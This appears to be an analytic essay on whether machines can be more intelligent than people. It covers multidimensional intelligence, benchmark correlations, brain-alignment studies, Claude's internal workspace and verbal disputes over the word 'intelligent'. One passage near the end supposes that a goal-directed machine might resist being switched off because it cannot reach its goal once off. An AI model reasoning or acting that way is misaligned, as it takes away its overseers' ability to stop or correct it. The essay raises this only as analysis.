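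Separating the two questions also changes what we can conclude from a system's mistakes and test scores. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. Under the linear model, one such mistake would suggest that the classifier is far below our level, but if intelligence has many dimensions, it shows only that the classifier has a blind spot. Similarly, language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but that doesn't show that they have the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people. Many blind spots would still count against a system, because it would fail at many goals.

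Schneider's savant systems are strange in this sense, combining superhuman skills with subhuman gaps. She warns that people who expect machines to become humanlike before they become superintelligent may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, but they point out that this doesn't by itself refute the linear model. Every hiker who reaches a summit passes three-quarters of its height, whichever path they take. Likewise, a machine climbing a single scale would have to pass the human level, though perhaps with a very unhuman mix of strengths and gaps. Their more radical claim is that the mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They expect AI systems to keep some gaps as long as their architecture differs from ours.

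### Trade-offs and the word "general"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He says people usually picture intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius much louder, and plenty of room above. If intelligence were like that, he argues, we should be able to rank parrots, squirrels, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence, and there is no scientific evidence of such an order. Squirrels can remember for years where they put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

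But Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything we do better than we do it. A machine that proved him wrong would be smarter than people in a clear sense. So his argument supports the claim that such a machine is unlikely, which is much weaker than the claim that the idea of one makes no sense.

His reason is that engineers always face trade-offs. A machine that does everything can't do each job as well as a specialised one, and after two centuries of industry no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. But trade-offs explain only why a generalist loses to specialists with similar resources. People are generalists too, and a machine may have far more memory, energy and training than a brain. A modern phone takes better photographs than a digital camera from the 1990s and calculates faster than a calculator of that time, although it does both jobs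 and many more.

In December 2025, two AI researchers argued publicly about whether even people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He said people use the term for human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which we play badly because we can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

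Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he described brains as approximate Turing machines (Turing machines are idealised general-purpose computers) and said their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess.

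Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant. They argue that with the time, memory and attention we have, we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that our intelligence seems general to us because we can't see the problems we are unable to handle. On their view, even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is good at chess only by human standards.

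Neither side's argument helps much in comparing one mind with another. If brains are Turing machines, a home computer from the 1980s could also do whatever a brain does, given unlimited time and memory, so Hassabis's kind of generality doesn't distinguish a brilliant mind from a very slow machine. Every finite system, including a person, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so this limit doesn't make any machine more general than people are.

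LeCun himself ranks minds by intelligence. *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, says he is well known for arguing that language models can't be as intelligent as a cat. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that machines will eventually surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent".

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to do any human task better than people, as well as useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They still expect the best systems to specialise, with different ones folding proteins and folding laundry. Such a machine might learn any single job better than a person without being able to do all of them at once, but it would still be a better learner than people across the whole range of human tasks.

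### Better at everything

Nobody needs a complete scale to say that a machine is more intelligent than a person if it is better at everything. Suppose there are three abilities, and a person scores (5, 5, 5). Machine A scores (9, 9, 6) and machine B scores (9, 9, 2). We can combine the scores with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to 1. The person's total is then always 5, and the machines' totals are

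$$A = 9 - 3w_3 \qquad B = 9 - 7w_3$$

| Weight on the third ability | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 4/7 | 5 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| 4/5 | 5 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Machine A beats the person whatever the weights, because its weighted average never falls below 6. Machine B beats the person only if the third ability has less than 4/7 of the weight. If we judge each system by its worst ability instead of an average, machine A still beats the person, by 6 to 5, while machine B loses by 5 to 2. The comparison with machine A also doesn't depend on the units, because we need to know only that it is better at each ability, not how much better.

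Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine works like this. It requires the machine to far surpass *all* the intellectual activities of any person, so the objection about weights doesn't apply to it. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this sort of comparison themselves when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". That ranks them without choosing a single metric.

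Being better at everything is a very strict condition, however. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can meet it across all computable environments, so the comparison has to use a shorter list of tasks. The condition gets harder to meet as the list grows. People would not even count as more intelligent than squirrels if the list included finding buried acorns, which squirrels do better.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is less demanding, since it covers only "virtually all" domains of interest. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of 100 abilities, and a machine scores 9 on 99 of them and 2 on the last. The person has the higher weighted average only if that last ability gets more than 4/7 of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still devise a model with such weights, but it would be clearly less plausible than the alternatives.

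A missing ability matters more when many others depend on it. A machine that forgot everything overnight might fail at most long projects, however well it reasoned, so this one gap could matter much more than a hundredth of the total. GPT-5 had a gap of this kind when it scored zero for storing long-term memories. Counting whole tasks instead of separate abilities helps, because a serious gap will then show up as many failures.

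Some pairs of minds still can't be ranked. Scott Alexander, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), says we can't necessarily answer whether Einstein or Beethoven was smarter, since one was better at physics and the other at composing. But we can say Einstein was smarter than a toddler, and Alexander thinks talk of intelligence only requires that we can make comparisons like this. He compares intelligence to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights, even if we can't say whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger.

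### Abilities that rise together

How often one system beats another at everything depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems would beat the other on all ten would be $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2 percent. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, the chance would be 2/11, or about 18 percent. With perfect correlation, one system would always win on all ten.

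People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander reports that scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between grip strength in the left and right hands. He adds that people do better than chimps, cows and fish on both parts, and that GPT-4 did better than earlier models on both.

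*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* objects that the two parts of the SAT are quite similar, since both ask questions in language and draw on some of the same knowledge. A better test of Alexander's claim would use abilities that have less in common. A commenter on the same post suggests two, saying that *g* also correlates with reaction speed and shooting accuracy.

Similarly, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in different categories correlate nearly as strongly (0.68) as those in the same category (0.79), so the pattern isn't only due to similar tests.

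Researchers have also used factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many scores by a few hidden quantities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies it to 156 language models and ten benchmarks, and finds that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a related method on 19 models and five benchmarks, and puts the figure at 90 percent. But it also finds almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models.

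The number of factors varies from study to study. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6 percent of the variation, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Burnell and colleagues found three factors and no single general one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes these differences to the changing mix of models and to benchmark sets that cover too few cognitive abilities.

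Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component in models' benchmark scores and a second that is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. Because the first component is large, Epoch AI publishes a single index of capability, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum. A very specialised model may score low on it despite being excellent in its own field.

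### How far the correlation reaches

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart score differently on almost any task. Suppose two old models score (20, 30) and (30, 20) on mathematics and coding, and two new ones score (80, 90) and (90, 80). Within each pair, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, it is about 0.95. A high correlation can therefore show that newer models are better at both, even if it doesn't help someone choose between two models of the same age.

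The choice of tests matters too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75 percent figure partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing. A single factor across ten such tests is little evidence about abilities that none of them requires.

Correlations also predict less about extreme cases than one might expect. Alexander notes that Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion and one of the best players ever, scored 135 on an IQ test. About one person in a hundred has an IQ that high. Kasparov's score supports the idea that abilities go together, but also shows that someone can be far more exceptional at one thing than at others. Likewise, a machine far better than us at mathematics might be only slightly better at something else, or worse.

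The most doubtful step is going from ranking models against each other to ranking them against people. One correlation describes differences among people and the other describes differences among AI models, but neither shows that people and models differ from each other in the same way. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts both on one scale, but calls this "arguably quite objectionable" because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so it also includes a version with four scales.

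Even a good ranking of models doesn't provide a unit of intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A steady rise in the index therefore doesn't show that models are getting more intelligent at a steady rate, and we can't use it to work out how many times more intelligent a later model is than GPT-5.

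Whether the correlation will continue depends on what causes it. Alexander thinks that a larger network with a cleverer design and more training data tends to get better at a very wide range of tasks. A comment on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* suggests that computing power may have the same role in AI that *g* has in people. If so, further growth could raise machine B's weak ability along with its strong ones, say from (9, 9, 2) to (12, 12, 6), and it would then beat the person at everything. But if developers mostly improve the skills they can easily train and test, it might go to (12, 12, 2), which would raise its average but leave the person better at the third ability. Alexander expects machines to surpass us in enough ways that comparing us to chimps will seem appropriate, though not in every way, since we don't surpass chimps in every way either.

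## Whether more capable systems are more like human brains

If machines worked more like human brains as they became more capable, the choice between defining intelligence by the brain and defining it by results would matter little. Both definitions would rank machines in the same order, at least up to the human level. To test whether machines do become more brain-like, researchers have compared the internal states of artificial neural networks with recordings of brain activity. They mostly find that brain-likeness rises with capability at first, then levels off while capability keeps growing.

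### Scoring likeness to a brain

In a typical study, people listen to stories in a brain scanner. The scanner tracks blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, as a sign of neural activity in each one. The researchers run the same stories through a language model and record its internal states, which are long lists of numbers. They then fit a regression that predicts each voxel's activity as a weighted sum of those numbers, and test it on stories they left out of the fitting. The raw score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity.

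Even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings are noisy. The scanner's own errors and a listener's wandering attention both add fluctuations that have nothing to do with the story. Researchers therefore divide the raw score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that the recordings allow:

$$\text{brain alignment} = \frac{r_{\text{model}}}{r_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

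If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the recordings and the ceiling is 0.4, the model scores 0.5. Researchers often estimate the ceiling by measuring how well other people's recordings predict one person's.

A model can score above a ceiling of this kind. Suppose each recording is the sum of a signal that the story produces in everyone and random noise with three times the signal's variance. Two people's recordings then have a correlation of $1/(1+3) = 0.25$, so that is the ceiling. A model that reproduced the shared signal exactly would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+3} = 0.5$ with either recording. Dividing by the ceiling would give it a score of $0.5/0.25 = 2$, as if it were twice as similar to a human brain as another human brain is.

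This happens because both recordings contain noise when we predict one person's from another's, but the model's internal states contain no scanner noise. Averaging the recordings of several other people removes some of the noise. In the example, averaging eight people raises the ceiling to 0.43, and averaging infinitely many raises it to 0.5, so that the perfect model scores exactly 1. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates its ceiling to infinitely many people, which makes the ceiling harder to pass.

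A score above 1 therefore shows that a model predicts someone's recordings better than other people's recordings do, but not that the model works more like that person's brain than another person's brain does. Similarly, a sharp drawing of someone may match a blurred photograph of them better than a blurred photograph of their identical twin does, although the twin is far more like them than any drawing.

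A high score below the ceiling can also be misleading. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained models, whose connections are still random, score about half as well as trained ones, apparently because even a random network combines each word with the words around it. On one dataset, trained models' raw scores fell by half when the researchers held out whole topics for testing instead of random sentences.

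Researchers also disagree about what alignment means. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites Antonello and Huth's argument that brains and models may represent similar features of language without computing the same thing. The regression would still produce a high alignment score in that case, because the right information only has to be present somewhere in the model. But the similarity is more than statistical, since the same paper reports that Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to generate sentences that increased or suppressed activity in people's language regions.

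### Language models and the language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues studied eight language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They tested each model at 34 points during its training on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared the models with five sets of recordings from the brain's language network, a group of regions, mostly on the left side, that respond strongly to language but not to music or arithmetic.

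Brain alignment stayed at its untrained level for about the first 128 million tokens. It then rose sharply until around 8 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the way through training, and stayed level after that. The models' grasp of grammar followed much the same course. Their world knowledge and reasoning developed later and kept improving after brain alignment had leveled off.

The models' behaviour also became less human. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict. The researchers compared the models' predictions with word-by-word reading times from 180 people for several stories. Early in training, the words that were hardest for a model to predict were also the ones that slowed people down. This match weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word, because they could now predict some of the words that slow human readers down. AlKhamissi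 and colleagues infer that the better models rely on different mechanisms from ours.

Earlier studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. This may be partly because a larger model gives the regression more numbers to work with. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model, larger models no longer reliably scored higher.

In newer work, *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) tested how well three families of models, with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, predicted brain activity recorded from nine people. Performance again levelled off, with 3-billion-parameter models predicting brain activity as well as much larger ones. In one family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had the same average score to three decimal places, 0.07 higher than the 1.5-billion model's.

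Oota and colleagues also compressed the models, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits. This made the models worse at grammar and at following a discourse, but most compression methods hardly changed their brain scores. So a model can lose some language ability without becoming less brain-like by this measure, just as a larger model can be more capable without becoming more brain-like.

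Language depends mostly on the left half of the brain, and as language models train, they become better at predicting activity there than in the right half. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) finds that this difference grows as a model learns grammar, but doesn't follow its progress in arithmetic or in matching brackets. The result holds for models from two families, and for one of them in French and Chinese as well as English.

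These findings fit what neuroscientists know about the language network, but that knowledge also limits what we can conclude from them about intelligence. People with brain damage confined to their language areas can still do mathematics and reason, so a model could learn to reason exactly as people do without scoring any higher on a measure that covers only the language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest comparing models with other brain networks, such as those for demanding problems and for understanding other minds. The models in these studies are also far weaker than the systems that now do well on ARC-AGI-3. The plateau is good evidence that language models don't keep becoming more like the language network as they improve, but weaker evidence about the brain as a whole.

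*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) seems to point the other way. It describes models that researchers trained to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks, and the paper concludes that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. This is compatible with a plateau, because a model could need some brain alignment to be competent without becoming more capable as alignment increases further.

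### Vision models

Research on vision separates a machine's behaviour from its internal states more clearly. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 neural networks to classify pictures. They varied the networks' size, design and training data, and compared the networks with the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects.

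They measured two kinds of similarity. For neural alignment, they used each network's internal states to predict recordings from electrodes in four areas of the ventral stream. For behavioural alignment, they checked whether the network confused the same objects with one another as primates do. In both cases, 1 is the highest score that the data allow. They then fitted curves to show how the scores depend on the amount of computation used in training, $C$, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations:

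$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

As $C$ grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero. Behavioural alignment therefore approaches 1, but neural alignment approaches only 0.48. The formulas give roughly these scores:

| Operations in training | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
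| $10^{21}$ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold for networks much larger than the ones they trained, so the bottom row in particular is only an extrapolation. But neural alignment levelled off in networks of different designs. Those with a structure closer to the visual system's, for instance with feedback connections, started with higher alignment and needed less data, though the others caught up with enough training and all ended at about the same level. Training the networks without labels didn't change the plateau either.

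Behavioural alignment rose steadily as the networks classified pictures more accurately, but neural alignment rose only up to a point. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, networks past that point became more familiar outwardly but not inwardly. Other researchers have found a similar plateau in vision models, and *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) draws the general conclusion stated in its title.

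Vision models behave more like people as they improve, while language models behave less like people, likely because they are trained to meet different standards. People decide the right label for a picture, so a more accurate classifier agrees with people more often. In next-word prediction, the right answer is whatever word comes next in the text, and a model can guess that better than any person. If this explanation is right, greater capability makes behaviour more human only where people decide the right answer.

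### A model of human choices

Researchers can also train a machine to behave like people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model made by further training Meta's language model Llama on records of more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In many of these experiments, a participant chooses repeatedly between options, such as two slot machines, and learns from the results.

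Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not trained on. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 percent for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 56 percent for the original Llama (geometric means, calculated from the published scores). It also predicted choices in experiments with new cover stories and in logical reasoning, which its training data did not include. In one study, it predicted people's decisions in economic games with 64 percent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 percent.

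Binz and colleagues trained Centaur only on human choices, but its internal states also became better than Llama's at predicting brain activity. This is the most relevant result for the brain definition, because learning to act more like people seems to have made the model somewhat more like them internally.

But this doesn't show that more capable machines are more brain-like. The extra training made Centaur more humanlike without making it much more capable, since its scores on standard AI benchmarks stayed about the same, with improvements on some. The original Llama could do far more than the psychologists' models, each of which handles only one kind of experiment, yet on average it predicted people's choices slightly less well than they did.

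Critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested its short-term memory. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and Bowers's team could prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, its memory also failed differently from a person's, because it either remembered a whole list or lost all of it. Bowers compares the problem to an analogue clock and a digital one, which can show the same time but work differently.

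Wei Liu and Nai Ding, two researchers at Zhejiang University, tested Centaur differently, replacing the instructions in some multiple-choice tasks with "Please choose option A," according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* A person would choose A, but Centaur tended to keep giving the answers that fitted the original task. Ding suspects that it had learned statistical shortcuts in the data, as an overprepared student might learn to guess the right exam answers without understanding the questions.

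*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". That may be too strong, given the improvement in predicting brain activity. But memory limits shape much of how people think, so a system that matches our choices without those limits probably makes many of them in a different way. Block made the same point earlier about conversation, using a hypothetical machine rather than a real one like Centaur.

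### A workspace inside a language model

The best evidence that capable machines come to resemble brains concerns how they organise information. It draws on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems, such as those for recognising faces or keeping one's balance, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them. People can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it, while the brain's other processing goes on automatically.

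Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers started from one mark of the human workspace, that people can put its contents into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

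$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for that token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list would change the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many positions in a thousand texts. Because the last layer determines which word comes out, this gives the internal pattern for each word in Claude's vocabulary that makes Claude more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. The researchers call the collection of these patterns the J-space.

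The researchers had selected the patterns only for their connection with speech, but the patterns also mattered for reasoning. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" becomes active before Claude answers "8", though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6". In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to those for China. Four different computations evidently used the same piece of information, as global workspace theory would predict.

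Other processing hardly uses the J-space. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". Claude then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents, Claude could still write fluently and pick facts out of a text, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

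Nobody designed the J-space, which emerged in training. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to turn Baars's idea into a detailed theory of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking, one that both brains and machines arrive at. They have an obvious interest in their own theory's success, but they also describe many differences:

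| | Human workspace | Claude's J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing | All-or-nothing in later layers for ambiguous input, but not yet fully shown |
| Capacity | Three or four items, by most estimates | About 25 words, which may amount to some six distinct ideas |
| Physical basis | Probably specialised neurons with long connections | Patterns across the same units that do everything else |
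| Activity over time | Loops between brain areas keep it going | One pass through the layers for each new token |

Claude also has something like the sparse representations that Hawkins considers essential to intelligence, since only a few of the J-space's many patterns are active at once. It lacks the constant rewiring that he considers equally essential, because its connections don't change during a conversation.

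The similarity is therefore more in what the workspace does than in how it is built. Gurnee and colleagues likewise claim that the J-space has many of the workspace's functions but only some of its architecture. This similarity would matter a lot under a coarse version of the brain definition, but very little under one that requires matching neurons.

Even if every capable machine needs a workspace, further gains in capability may not make machines more like us. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and the same limit probably wouldn't help a machine reason better. A machine that could keep a hundred ideas in its workspace and combine them freely would probably solve harder problems than we can, but it would be less like a human brain than a machine that could keep only four.

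### Machines that people take for human

In some experiments, people judge machines to be human more often than they judge real people to be. In Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, interrogators chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with instructions to play a shy young person who used internet slang, interrogators chose it as the person 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

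Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human much less often when it didn't have the instructions. To seem human, it had to hide most of what it could do, much as Turing expected a machine would need to hide its skill at arithmetic.

Miller and colleagues found a similar effect with pictures in 2023. They showed 124 adults photographs of white people and AI-generated white faces, and the participants judged the generated faces to be human more often than the real ones. Those who made the most mistakes were the most confident. The image generator is long out of date, but the explanation is still useful. The generated faces tended to be more average and better proportioned than real ones, and participants took this as a sign that the faces were real. A computer program that used the same features could tell the two kinds of face apart quite accurately.

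"More human than human" here means closer to what observers expect a human to be like. The generated faces differed from real faces in ways that people mistook for humanness. Like the recognition experiments that Tversky cites, these results are about how things seem to an observer, so they don't refute the ceiling argument.

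## What the choice of definition changes in arguments about AI

Two people can agree about what a machine does and how it works, yet disagree about whether it is intelligent. Suppose a program designs better drugs than any chemist. One person says it is more intelligent than a chemist, at least at chemistry. The other defines intelligence as functioning like a human brain, and so says it can't be. Both expect the same results from the drugs, so they seem to disagree only about a word.

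The philosopher William James described a dispute of this kind. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side, always facing him. The dispute is about whether he also goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north of it, then the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. James thought that once people see the difference, they have nothing left to argue about.

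### Restating a claim without the disputed word

The philosopher David Chalmers turns this idea into a test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, one that would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, they disagree about more than the word. For example, people arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer can usually drop the word and still disagree about what the defendant did. In a dispute about whether Pluto is a planet, the two sides may find that they agree about everything else about Pluto.

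The test can fail if a language has too few words. If "good" were the only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. "Intelligence" is unlikely to cause this problem, because people can state both the brain definition and the outcome definition without it.

When people dispute what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with two new ones. Let "intelligence₁" mean working like a human brain, and "intelligence₂" mean achieving one's aims across many tasks. Nothing can have more intelligence₁ than a human brain, but a machine could have more intelligence₂ than any person. Anyone can accept both statements, so the puzzle about hyperintelligence disappears. But people can still disagree about whether a machine could have a great deal of intelligence₂ with very little intelligence₁. Deep Blue showed that this is possible in chess.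 Hawkins thinks a machine with broad abilities would need at least three features of the neocortex, and choosing a definition can't settle whether he is right.

Yudkowsky proposed a stricter version of the test in his 2008 blog post *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*. He describes baseball without its usual vocabulary, as an artificial conflict between groups in which you hit a thrown spheroid with a long wooden cylinder and run between four safe positions. His version also bans synonyms and new short names for the same thing. A claim about AI could not use "smart", "AGI" or "superintelligence", and even "intelligence₂" would break the rule. Chalmers's new terms do no harm while everyone remembers what they stand for, but Yudkowsky worries that people stop thinking about the details once they have a convenient name.

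A description can easily be narrower than the word it replaces. Describing a baseball bat as wooden leaves out aluminium bats, which one reader pointed out people often use. Similarly, replacing "intelligent" with "made of firing neurons" excludes a computer emulation of a brain, which many defenders of the brain definition would want to include.

### From "not like a brain" to "no match for us"

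The test is most useful for arguments that change the meaning of "intelligent" halfway through. One of them goes like this:

1. This machine doesn't work like a human brain, so it isn't intelligent.
2. Something that isn't intelligent can't outdo us at science, business or war.
3. So this machine can't outdo us at those things.

The first step uses the brain definition, but the second sounds obvious only under the outcome definition, where being unintelligent means being bad at achieving one's aims. If we replace "intelligent" with the brain definition in the second step, it becomes the claim that only something that works like a human brain could outdo us at science, business or war. That might be true, but it isn't obvious, and someone would have to show what those activities require that chess does not.

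Yudkowsky recalls losing patience with a related argument on a panel with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. As he remembers it, Lanier said that no machine could be intelligent because it was just a machine, and that calling one intelligent was "bad poetry". Yudkowsky asked whether Lanier would still say this about a program that repeatedly rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology, flew to Alpha Centauri and built a Dyson sphere (a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy).

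Lanier could consistently have said yes. Yudkowsky's example doesn't prove that "intelligent" refers to results, but it shows that the program would be just as powerful if we refused to call it intelligent. Lanier may never have denied this. In Yudkowsky's brief account, Lanier's conclusion is about what to call machines, not what they can do. That account is the only one here, and it gives Yudkowsky's side.

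The two men also debated on video in 2008. The list of topics in *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008) includes Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered Microsoft Office users unwanted help. In the comments on *BHTV Jaron Lanier and Yudkowsky*, most viewers found Lanier evasive, but some tried to restate his position. One took him to mean that people who believe in strong AI have written bad software and will probably write more of it. Another thought he was warning that when a problem has too many unknowns, people's reasoning about it starts to resemble religion.

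If these viewers understood him correctly, Lanier avoided the word because he thought programmers who see software as a tool might make better products than those who see it as a mind. One could test this by comparing their products. But the claim is about how people should design software, and a machine could still outdo us even if its designers had been wrong to call it intelligent.

### From "better than us" to "like us inside"

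Another argument changes the meaning in the opposite direction:

1. This machine outperforms us at a wide range of tasks, so it is intelligent.
2. Intelligent beings understand what they are doing, and want things such as respect and freedom.
3. So this machine understands what it is doing, and wants respect and freedom.

The first step of this argument uses the outcome definition, but the evidence for the second step comes almost entirely from people. Without the word "intelligence", the argument is that anything that outperforms people must resemble them inside. Comparisons of AI models with brain recordings give little support for this as a general rule, because the models' similarity to the brain levelled off while they kept getting more capable.

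People use this argument to reach both hopeful and frightening conclusions. Some expect a very intelligent machine to see that cruelty is wrong, as a wise person would, and others expect it to resent taking orders. Neither conclusion follows from high performance. A machine might still resist being switched off, but for a simpler reason than resentment or fear of death. If it has a goal and can plan, it may work out that it can't reach the goal once it is off.

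Programmers can encourage the same mistake by the names they choose. TurnTrout's *Danger of suggestive terminology* quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned AI researchers in the 1970s against calling the main loop of a program "understand". McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. Renaming the loop removes only the evidence that came from its label, because the loop still does the same things.

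A machine may still resemble us for other reasons. Language models learn from human writing, so they could well pick up human concepts, and perhaps human motives too. But that resemblance would come from their training data, and an equally capable machine trained only on physics simulations might have neither.

### Rao's case against superintelligence

The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, argues that people who fear superintelligence make a very similar mistake. He accepts that AI carries ordinary engineering risks, such as killer drones and trading programs that lose billions. But he thinks fears specific to AI come from attributing "super" versions of human traits to machines. He calls sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence "pseudo-traits" because he thinks people usually talk about them too vaguely to mean anything.

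Rao describes how people come to believe in superintelligence. They start with something measurable, such as how many moves ahead a Go program looks, extend the trend, and call the result a great increase in intelligence. Then they assume that intentions and awareness have grown with it, so they imagine a being with superhuman purposes of its own. Rao replies that a bus timetable arguably "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead, and that nobody should infer from this that it has a mind.

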